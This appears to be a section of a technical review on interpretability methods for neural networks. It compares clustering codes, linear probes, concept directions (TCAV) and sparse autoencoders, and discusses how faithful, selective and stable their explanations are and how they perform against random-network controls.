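When researchers add codes afterwards, the model's own computation stays continuous. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an explanation drawn from a simplified substitute is first an explanation of the substitute. It applies to the original model only if the substitute is faithful to that model.

A close link between codes and labels doesn't prove that the codes drive the prediction. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports that the word "entertainment" got one code in a negative film review and a different one in a positive review. Negative reviews supplied 91% of the tokens with the first code, and positive reviews supplied 97% of those with the second. The codes clearly reflect information inside the model, but these percentages don't show whether the model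 uses that information to make its prediction.

One test is to remove what the code represents from the original model and see whether the answer changes. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) fitted codes to the last layer of several language models that classify texts. For each code, they averaged the vectors assigned to it, which gave a direction v. They then removed that direction from the vector h that the model uses for its decision:

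$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2} \, v$$

On a task that sorted news stories into four topics, this changed RoBERTa's confidence by 0.726 on average. It changed Llama 2's confidence by only 0.028, so the code's direction contributed little to Llama 2's answer. Directions from plain k-means had similar effects, 0.718 for RoBERTa and 0.010 for Llama 2.

A large effect is also inconclusive, because the average of a code's vectors contains everything they have in common, including features shared by all texts, and removing those features could itself disrupt the prediction. Removing the direction of an unrelated code for comparison would help show whether the effect is specific to the original code.

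Another test is to replace the original vector with the centre of its cluster and check whether the model still gives the same answer. This shows whether the code preserves everything the model needs, whereas removing a direction shows only whether the model needs something in that direction.

### Clusters that fail on new structures

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) used the replacement test on a small transformer that had learned to match brackets. The model had to predict the correct closing bracket in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. This requires finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

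The model's second attention layer does the search. It computes a query vector and a key vector for each position, and a position attends most to earlier positions whose keys best match its query. Friedman and colleagues used k-means to cluster the queries and keys separately from 1,000 training sequences. They then replaced every query and key with its nearest cluster centre and compared the simplified model with the original.

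The clusters were easy to interpret. With 16 clusters each for queries and keys, the queries mostly grouped by nesting depth, and the nearest key cluster usually had the same depth. This suggests that the model matches brackets by depth, which is a sensible way to solve the task.

The simplified model behaved much like the original on new sequences with familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, but less so on unfamiliar arrangements and deeper nesting. The original model was almost perfect on the unfamiliar arrangements and about 75% accurate on the deeper nesting, so a researcher who trusted the clusters would have underestimated its accuracy. The clusters captured depth roughly but lost finer distinctions that the model needed in new cases.

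Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that complete computer code. In those models, they simplified the vectors by keeping only their main directions instead of clustering them. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java, the training language, than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. When the task was to repeat a word from earlier in the program, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. But they found no clear gap for Java programs with deeper nesting than in training.

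### Why clusters miss features the model uses

A model may depend on a feature that accounts for little of the variation in its embeddings. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to report two facts about a row of zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. That layer's vectors formed two clusters along the two directions in which they varied most, and the clusters differed only in the easy fact.

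K-means minimises squared distance, so it tends to separate vectors by their largest differences. Suppose an easy feature sets the first number of a vector to 3 or −3, and a hard feature sets the second to 1 or −1. If all four combinations are equally common, two centroids that separate the vectors by the easy feature leave an average squared error of 1, compared with 9 if they separate them by the hard feature. Minimising the error therefore favours codes that leave out the hard feature, even if the model's prediction depends on both features equally.

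A classifier trained on such codes can't use the hard feature, so its accuracy drops noticeably. If the codes only describe a finished model, the model still uses the feature, but the description omits it with no sign that anything is missing. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the clusters on more varied data may help, but add that weakly represented features could still be lost.

### A catalogue built on one dataset

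A list of named codes also depends on the pictures used to make it. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tests three methods that explain an image classifier through labelled concepts. Explanations of the same classifier differed greatly depending on whether the labelled examples came from ADE20k or Pascal, two photograph collections. The researchers conclude that such explanations apply only to images like those used to produce them.

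*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) attributes the differences partly to noise and partly to how common each concept is in each collection. The second cause applies directly to codes that people name by counting the images that contain them. Suppose the ring code occurs in 60% of doughnut photographs and 30% of onion-ring photographs. In a collection with 900 doughnut and 100 onion-ring photographs, its precision for doughnuts is 95%. If those numbers are reversed, its precision for doughnuts is 18% and "onion rings" becomes the better name, even though the code and the classifier are the same.

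For the recipe classifier, a new dataset can make the names wrong but not the contributions, which are the same for every picture with a given code. For codes fitted to the additive classifier, the contributions can be wrong too. If x̂_v is the picture's embedding with each block replaced by its centroid, the error in the score for dish y is

$$w_y \cdot V(\hat{x}_v - x_v)$$

Each centroid is the average of the blocks assigned to it, so these errors average to zero over the pictures used to build the codebook, but they may not for other pictures. For example, if all the photographs in a new collection are dimly lit, their embeddings may differ from the centroids in the same way, which would push the scores in the same direction.

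The small gap in accuracy between the 2018 classifiers doesn't show that codes describe the additive classifier faithfully. Kiela and colleagues trained the two separately. With scores of 89.5% and 90.4% on the recipe pages, the classifiers could disagree on anywhere from 0.9% to 20.1% of them. A direct test would put the centroids into the additive classifier and compare its answers with its original ones page by page, on both recipe photographs and unfamiliar ones.

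## How continuous features are inspected

Researchers can also inspect a continuous embedding as it is, without replacing it with codes. The main methods differ in what the analyst has to supply and in how they can mislead:

| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Embeddings, with labels for one property | How well the embeddings predict the property | The model may not use the information |
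| Concept direction | Example pictures of a concept, and the model | How often a class score rises along the direction | The direction may mix several concepts |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled embeddings | A list of units to name | The units leave out part of the embedding |
| Nearest words in context | Image patches and a library of captions | Words and phrases for each patch | The words may not matter to the model's answer |

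### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that an analyst trains to predict one chosen property from a model's embeddings. The model itself stays frozen, so training changes only the probe. Suppose someone wants to know whether ResNet's embedding of a recipe photograph records if there is a plate in the picture:

1. Label a few thousand photographs "plate" or "no plate".
2. Run them through ResNet and keep the 2,048 numbers, x, for each photograph.
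3. Using most of the photographs, find weights q and a constant b that make σ(q · x + b) high for pictures with a plate and low for the others. The function σ turns any number into a probability.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining photographs.

If half the photographs show a plate and the probe gets 90% of the held-out ones right, the embedding contains information about plates, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. An accuracy near 50% would be harder to interpret, because the information could be missing or in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

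A successful probe for plates doesn't show that the recipe classifier uses information about them. In the additive classifier, the matrix V converts the 2,048 image numbers into at most 100. An embedding can therefore change in at least 1,948 independent directions without changing any dish's score. If the information about plates lies in those directions, a probe on the embedding can find it with perfect accuracy even though the classifier ignores it.

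Looking at one matrix isn't enough to check whether a deep network uses the information a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of information left over from earlier processing, which later layers never use. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found high probe accuracy for properties that a model didn't need for its task.

As with codes, researchers have to intervene on a model to show that it uses a property. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes amnesic probing, which compares the effect of removing the directions that predict the property with that of removing the same number of random directions.

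Probes can be informative even when interventions have no reliable effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found probes informative in both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along a single direction had a clear effect in Chameleon-7B (33.2 percentage points on the study's measure) but no reliable effect in BAGEL. Intervening on 16 directions at once in BAGEL had no selective effect either. The study attributes this to the information in BAGEL being entangled with the model's general abilities.

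### Checking the probe with random labels

A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task itself, using the embedding only to recognise the item. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using the embeddings of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set and kept it wherever the word occurred. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

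They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Embeddings | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
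| Untrained network on ELMo's word embeddings | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The accuracies on the real tags are all within about one point of each other, even for the untrained network, so they hardly help in comparing the embeddings. The large probe memorised most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The second layer has slightly lower accuracy than the first but higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

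A comparable control for the plate probe would give each dish a random label, so that all doughnut pictures might count as "plate" and all sushi pictures as "no plate". Giving each photograph its own random label would be useless, because no probe could predict the labels of new photographs. Suppose the probe gets 78% right on the dish-level task. It would score roughly that by recognising the dish as often as the image-only classifier does, 56.7% of the time, and guessing otherwise. The selectivity is then only 12 points, and much of the 90% could come from knowing which dishes people usually serve on plates. Testing the probe on doughnuts alone, some on plates and some in boxes, would show whether it detects the plate.

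Some researchers object to how control tasks are built. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe got 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

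An alternative is to measure how much effort the probe needs, which Voita and Titov (2020) did by calculating how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* recounts that a probe in one layer reached 97.5% accuracy on the real task and 91.9% on a control task with random labels, but the real labels took 85 kilobits to transmit and the random labels took 470.

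### A probe for "tastes good"

Even a selective probe may detect something that only correlates with the property. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, trained linear probes for 278 attributes of everyday objects, such as "is green", "is dangerous" and "tastes good". They averaged the embeddings of each object's pictures and tested the probes on objects not in the training set.

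Each probe's score is its F1 minus the F1 of random predictions with the same label frequencies. The average score was 50.1 for SigLIP, an image network trained on pictures with captions, and 47.0 for Swin-V2, which was trained on pictures alone. An untrained copy of SigLIP scored 15.4, so the network's structure accounts for part of the result.

Taste is not visible in a photograph, and Oneata and colleagues suggest that the probe for "tastes good" may simply detect food, which the embeddings represent well. Across the attributes, probes did better when most of the matching objects belonged to one broad category, such as food or animals, with a correlation between 0.41 and 0.59 for the trained networks. The code for pink boxes in the earlier example has the same problem.

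### Concept directions

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went a step further and measured whether a class score depends on the direction a probe finds. Their method is called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", an analyst does the following:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
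2. Run both sets through the network, and train a linear classifier to separate them by their values in one layer.
3. Take the direction v at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the zebra score changes when the layer's values move slightly along v.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the score rises.

If a(x) is the list of the layer's values for picture x, h_y is the score for class y as a function of those values, and X_y is the set of pictures of that class, the last two steps are

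$$S(x) = \nabla h_y(a(x)) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_y : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_y|}$$

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. The concept "dotted" scored high for zebras in one layer of a network but failed this test.

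Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score, correctly judged whether the caption or the picture mattered more only 52% of the time. The researchers didn't give people the TCAV scores in the same test.

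The TCAV score counts only the sign of S(x), so a tiny effect on every picture scores as high as a large one. For the additive recipe classifier, TCAV can only be 0 or 1, because the classifier's score for a dish changes along v at the same rate, w_y · Vv, for every picture. If moving towards "plate" raised every dish's score by the same amount, TCAV would be 1 for all 101 dishes, even though plates would have no influence on which dish the classifier chose. The rates are more useful than the TCAV score for a classifier like this.

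A direction can also capture more than the concept it was named after. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because chief executives wear suits. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a positive TCAV score may come from a related concept, and that a direction can represent different aspects of a concept in different layers. It recommends testing several layers and checking how the directions of related concepts overlap. A direction can also depend on where in the picture the concept appears, but this doesn't affect ResNet's final 2,048 numbers, which are averages over the whole picture.

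### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV both require the analyst to name a concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions from unlabelled embeddings, then describes each embedding as a sum of a few of them. For an embedding x, it calculates

$$z = \sigma(E^\top (x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = D^\top z + b$$

The encoder matrix E and the function σ give a strength z_k for each unit k. In the simplest version, σ (here a different function from the probe's) replaces negative values with zero. The decoder matrix D has one row per unit, which is that unit's direction. The reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its unit's strength, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimise

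$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many units or large strengths. Other versions leave out the second term and keep only the K largest strengths.

K-means fits the same scheme. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes many methods as ways to approximate a table of embeddings A by a product ZD, where Z holds the strengths and D holds the directions. The methods differ in what they allow in Z. In k-means, each picture has a single unit with a strength of 1, and that unit's direction is the cluster's centroid. In an SAE, a picture can have several units, each with any positive strength. Product quantisation lies in between, with one unit of strength 1 for each block.

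Suppose ten features, such as a plate, a fork or icing, can each be present or absent independently. They can combine in 1,024 ways, and k-means needs a centroid for every combination to tell them all apart. An SAE needs only ten units if each feature has its own direction, and it can also record that the icing is thick and the fork barely visible. But each picture then has a list of units with strengths instead of a single code, and weak values can again be hard to interpret.

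If someone fitted an SAE to the additive recipe classifier's image embeddings, unit k would contribute exactly z_k(w_y · Vd_k) to a dish's score, where d_k is the unit's direction. But these contributions, plus a constant from b, would add up to the score for the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original embedding x, as with codes fitted to a finished model.

The list of units is also unstable. Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes in the number of units, the required sparsity or the starting values can produce very different units with a similar reconstruction error. They suggest checking whether a few of an SAE's directions can be combined to recover concepts that people have labelled. This standard is partial because it covers only concepts that someone has already thought of.

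SAE units can also help to explain a probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked units by how closely they matched a probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's output. Removing the units that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answers substantially more than removing the same number of random units or of units that ranked high only for matching the probe. The probe's direction evidently combined information the model used with information it didn't.

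### How similar a unit's pictures are

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested SAEs on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They measured how alike the pictures are that activate a unit. Their monosemanticity score compares every pair of pictures n and m using a separate image network, which gives the similarity s_nm, and counts a pair more heavily if both pictures activate the unit strongly:

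$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

Here ã_n is the unit's value for picture n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. With that formula, a unit that responds to few pictures would score close to zero. This doesn't fit the reported results, which were probably computed with the version given here.

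In CLIP's last layer, the original units' scores averaged 0.0135 and barely varied. An SAE with the same number of units averaged 0.16, and its best unit reached 0.82. About 90% of its units scored higher than the original ones. The gap is this large partly because of how the score is calculated. Most pictures activate an original unit to a middling degree, so its score is close to the average similarity of any two pictures, even if the pictures that activate it most share a clear theme.

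To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 top pictures for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. In total, 71 annotators ranked 1,000 pairs, and the majority of three answers decided each pair. In the main text, people agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases, rising from 55.7% when the two scores were closest to 93.5% when they were furthest apart. The appendix gives a range of 56% to 100%, which works out at about 81% overall. In both versions, people mostly agreed with the score when the difference was large, but agreed little more often than chance when it was small.

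The annotators didn't have to name anything, so this is evidence that people's judgements of similarity agree with the score, but not that people can say what a unit represents. They also saw only the 16 pictures that activate the unit most strongly, not those that activate it weakly.

Allowing fewer active units made each one more uniform but left out more of the embedding:

| Maximum active units | Share of variation reconstructed | Average score |
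|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

An SAE with one active unit is close to k-means, except that the unit's strength can vary. That setting has the most uniform units but misses more than two thirds of the variation.

Pach and colleagues also changed units directly. They attached an SAE to the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a love poem. As they turned up a unit for pencils, the poem became more about pencils. In a larger test, they raised one unit at a time and asked for a one-word description of the picture. With the blank picture, the average similarity between the answer and the unit's top pictures rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of picture and class name averaged 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283. Changing the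 units can therefore influence what the model writes, but this doesn't show how much they contribute to ordinary answers.

### Reading image patches in words

SAE units have no names until someone looks at the pictures that activate them. LatentLens takes its words from captions, so it needs no separate naming step. Krojer and colleagues used it to find fitting words for 68% of image patches. It can compare a patch at any layer of the language model with caption words stored from eight layers, and it returns each matching word with its caption. A patch showing a clock tower might return "clocks" from the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". In a sample of 50 patches, the caption text before the word improved the description in 64% of cases and made it misleading in 8%.

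An older method, LogitLens, treats the patch's vector as if it came from the language model's last layer and lists the words the model would predict from it. It found fitting words for only 24% of patches, partly because a word that is likely to come next may not describe the patch. On a patch with the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while LogitLens returned continuations such as "potato".

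The standard for a fitting word was generous, so the 68% needs a baseline. When Krojer and colleagues applied LatentLens to a connector that had barely begun training, about 12% of patches had a fitting word, compared with 71% at the end of training. Roughly 65–75% of the accepted interpretations named something visible in the patch itself.

Whether patches are readable also depends on the training task. When Krojer and colleagues trained a connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, the share of patches with fitting words dropped by 34 percentage points, to about 38%. The words that still fit were mostly generic, such as "upper" and "background". Even repeating the caption training with a different random seed changed half of the five nearest words on average, though the new words had similar meanings.

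Krojer and colleagues did not study whether a patch's nearest words reflect what the model uses to produce its answers. One of their results is a reason not to assume that they do. Models with the image network DINOv2 had patches about as readable as those of the other models, but wrote much worse captions, scoring 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10 against 6.6 to 7.1.

### Starting from a question or from a list

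With a probe, an analyst can test only for a property they have already thought of. If the recipe classifier relied on pink bakery boxes, a probe for plates would not reveal it. TCAV has the same limit. Codes and SAE units give the analyst a list of items to name, and a code for pink boxes would be on that list even if no one had suspected that the classifier used them. The analyst would still have to recognise what the code's pictures have in common. The list may also have no entry for plates, because that information is spread over many codes or units. LatentLens comes closer to providing such a list, but its descriptions can use only words from its captions.

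Probes also work on codes. For the 2018 classifier, a linear probe would learn one weight per code and add up the weights of a picture's four codes. If it used only one block, its best estimate for each code would be the share of that code's pictures that show a plate, which an analyst could also find by counting. Comparing a probe on the codes with one on the original embedding would show how much information about plates the quantisation removed. This classifier receives only the codes from the picture, so if a flexible probe can't detect plates from them, the plate probably has little effect on the prediction.

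## Direct comparisons of clusters, neurons and directions

Kiela and colleagues presented their codes as easier to interpret than continuous features, but they did not score the two on the same test. Other researchers have made this comparison in ordinary image networks, describing the same network's embeddings with clusters, single neurons and other directions. Clusters usually score higher than single neurons. It is much less clear that discreteness is the reason, and in later tests, units with largely random directions could also get high scores.

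These comparisons repeatedly use two methods of finding directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, each at right angles to the others, and a picture's strength along each can be positive or negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rewrites each embedding as a sum of directions, much as an SAE does, but allows no negative numbers anywhere, so the parts cannot cancel each other out.

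### Clusters beat neurons on an automatic score

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* compared neurons with clusters in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The study ran k-means on the values of the 256 neurons in an early layer. For each neuron and each cluster, it averaged the similarity between every pair of the five pictures that activated that neuron or cluster most. It measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how another image network processes the two pictures.

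The scores have arbitrary units, and values closer to zero mean more similar pictures. Clusters averaged −0.0159, and the best SAE averaged −0.0188. Clusters also scored better than neurons, PCA, NMF and independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made no difference.

To check the score, the researchers used LPIPS to answer the picture-matching questions from *Scale Alone* and compared the results with people's answers. Agreement reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only in early layers, so they compared clusters and neurons only in an early layer. The recipe classifier uses the end of its network, where the score matches human judgement less well.

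These clusters also weren't discrete codes, because each picture had a graded value for every cluster, just as it does for every neuron. In some analyses, that value depended on the picture's distance from the cluster's centre. The top five pictures are then close to the centre in all 256 numbers, whereas a neuron's top five need only share a high value in one. One would therefore expect the cluster's pictures to look more alike even if the network had learned nothing.

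The results fit this explanation. Clusters already beat neurons in an untrained copy of the network, and they beat single recording sites in data from the brains of macaque monkeys. Colour was a good guide to which pictures activated a unit in the untrained network, and class labels became a better guide after training.

Clusters still did better in a harder test with pictures that activated the units less strongly, so their advantage isn't limited to the top five pictures. The advantage was largest when the researchers judged similarity by colour and smaller when they judged it by class label.

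Combining neurons can help even without clustering. The researchers summed the values of each pair of neurons in the layer. Most pairs scored worse than their better neuron, but a good fraction scored higher than either one.

### People match clusters to pictures

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, used human participants to test clusters, NMF and PCA. They applied each method to pictures of one class at a time, at the last layer that has separate values for each position in the picture. They extracted ten units per class and kept the five with the most weight in the network's decision.

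Participants saw a picture with the area for one unit highlighted, next to five rows of example pictures, one row per unit. They picked the row that matched the highlighted area. Each participant practised on five pictures and then did 15 more, and also described each unit in one or two words. The 157 participants were in nine groups averaging about 17 people, one group for each combination of method and network.

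| Network and pictures | NMF | Clusters | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

Guessing would give a score of 20%. NMF scored higher than PCA on all three networks (p < 0.001 for each). Clusters also beat PCA at that significance level on the two ResNets, but on Inception-V3 the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.754). NMF was significantly better than clusters only on Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, which probably raised PCA's scores the most, since its groups scored closest to chance.

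People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, the PCA group reported average confidence of 78.3% and got 37.8% right, while the NMF group reported 77.7% and got 74.4% right. Researchers who only asked users whether an explanation made sense would therefore have missed a large difference in accuracy.

Asking people for one- or two-word descriptions comes closer to testing whether they can name a unit. Zhang and colleagues used word embeddings to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit were. On the bird pictures, the similarity was 0.70 for NMF, 0.70 for clusters and 0.59 for PCA. On ImageNet, the differences between the methods were not significant.

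Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the layer's values from the units and checked whether the network still gave the same answers. PCA preserved the most of the network's original answers, NMF came close, and clusters, which reduce each position to a single centre, preserved the fewest.

This study is direct evidence that people can recognise what the members of a cluster have in common. It doesn't show that clusters are better than neurons, because no group saw neurons. The graded NMF units did at least as well as the discrete ones, so the study doesn't show that discrete units are better either.

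### Sparse by definition

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, compared the same three methods without human participants, using ten ImageNet classes and three networks. These are their results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Sparsity | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
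| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The methods rank in the same order on the other two networks. K-means is the sparsest and most stable but reconstructs the embeddings worst. Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as a compromise.

Sparsity is the share of units that are off for a given picture. K-means always turns on exactly one unit, so with 20 clusters its sparsity is 19/20, or 0.95, whatever the clusters contain. A high value means that a person has few units to look at for each picture, but it doesn't show that those units are easy to understand.

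To measure instability, Fel and colleagues ran each method on different subsets of the pictures, paired up the resulting directions and checked how far apart they pointed. The result for k-means is reassuring, because if a codebook's entries changed completely with each new sample, they would need new names each time. But the measure probably makes k-means look more stable than it is. ResNet's values are never negative, and all the pictures in a run show the same class, so the cluster centres are likely to point in roughly similar directions even when they represent different things. PCA directions are at right angles to each other, so a wrong pairing increases the measured instability much more.

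Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, built clusters into a classifier. It recognises 12 kinds of object, such as bicycles and cars, by comparing each part of a picture with vectors attached to the surface of a three-dimensional box, one box per class. The original classifier has tens of thousands of these vectors. Pham and colleagues replaced them with 20 per class:

| Method | Accuracy | Sparsity | Distance from original vectors |
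|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 99.5% | – | – |
| K-means | 99.36% | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| PCA | 99.39% | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| NMF | 99.25% | 0.63 | 0.83 |

They chose k-means because it scored best on the last two measures, which they treat as measures of interpretability and faithfulness. The sparsity of 0.95 again follows from having 20 clusters. The last column compares the overall distribution of the new vectors with that of the old ones. It doesn't test whether a unit's name predicts what the classifier does.

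The accuracy figures are more useful because the classifier actually runs on the cluster centres. With twenty centres per class, its accuracy drops by only 0.14 points. But all three methods stay within 0.25 points of the original classifier's accuracy, so the task may be too easy to show what each one loses.

### Nearly random units can score well

A score that measures whether units have captured something a network learned should drop when the units or the network is random. Researchers have tested this mostly on SAEs for language models.

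In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether four types of SAE could recover a known list of directions from artificial data. They made each vector of 100 numbers by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, with some directions much more common than others. All four SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three found only 7–9% of the directions and the best found 43%. The directions they found were almost all among the most common. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the directions that make up the data.

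For real data, Korznikov and colleagues used the language model Gemma-2-2B and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, they fixed its directions at random values. In a milder version, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. They scored each unit by having one language model describe it from the texts that activated it most, and another use that description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it.

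| Test | Fully trained | Held near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The text of the study gives 0.88 instead of 0.87 for the first test. In either case, the score hardly separates the two SAEs.

The restricted SAE is not really random, because its directions can still change considerably during training. At a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, a direction can have a perpendicular part 60% as long as the whole. Completely fixed directions did worse on the editing test, scoring 0.57 to 0.62, but at one setting they matched the fully trained SAE at detecting concepts, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE with tens of thousands of units will have some that match a concept by chance.

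In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained ordinary SAEs on the randomized models. In many settings, descriptions of these SAEs' units were about as accurate as descriptions of units from SAEs trained on the original models, particularly with larger models. Accuracy fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding.

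Different words produce different values even in a random network, so some of its units can be easy to describe. A unit that responds to only one word may therefore reflect the text more than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found that units in random networks mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, while units in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. The untrained image network shows a similar pattern, with colour in place of single words.

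A finding that people could name most of the image codes from 2018 would need the same control, because codes from an untrained ResNet might group pictures by colour, and people could easily name groups such as "mostly brown" or "white background".

### Which scores can be trusted

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran such controls on images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They compared trained SAEs with an SAE that had random weights and with purely random values. The images came from CUB, a set of bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes such as belly pattern, and COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

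The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues had used to show that SAE units are more uniform than neurons, differed little between the three conditions. Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over all units, and they acknowledge that it wasn't designed for this. Another measure, based on whether neighbouring embeddings remain neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

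Two scores did separate trained from random. For one, Klotz and colleagues treated each SAE unit as on or off. For each labelled attribute, they looked for up to three units that predicted the attribute whenever at least one of them was on, and they scored the predictions with F1. Allowing several units helped, because an attribute such as "striped belly" may be spread over more than one.

The other score uses edited pictures. An image generator changed one attribute and left the rest alone, for instance turning a plain belly into a striped one, and the researchers removed bad edits. This gave 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes with an object removed. They then checked whether the matched units responded:

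$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here Δ_add is the average change in whether any unit for the added attribute is on, and Δ_rem is the same average for the removed attribute. If the units for stripes always switched on and those for a plain belly always switched off, the score would be 1 − (−1) = 2. The score was close to zero for untrained SAEs and for random values.

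A good match with the labels didn't guarantee a good response to edits. With one type of SAE on the bird pictures, the match improved as the number of units grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The extra units probably matched attributes by detecting things that usually accompany them, just as a code for pink boxes can match doughnuts.

Both tests would work on codes without modification, since a code is already on or off.

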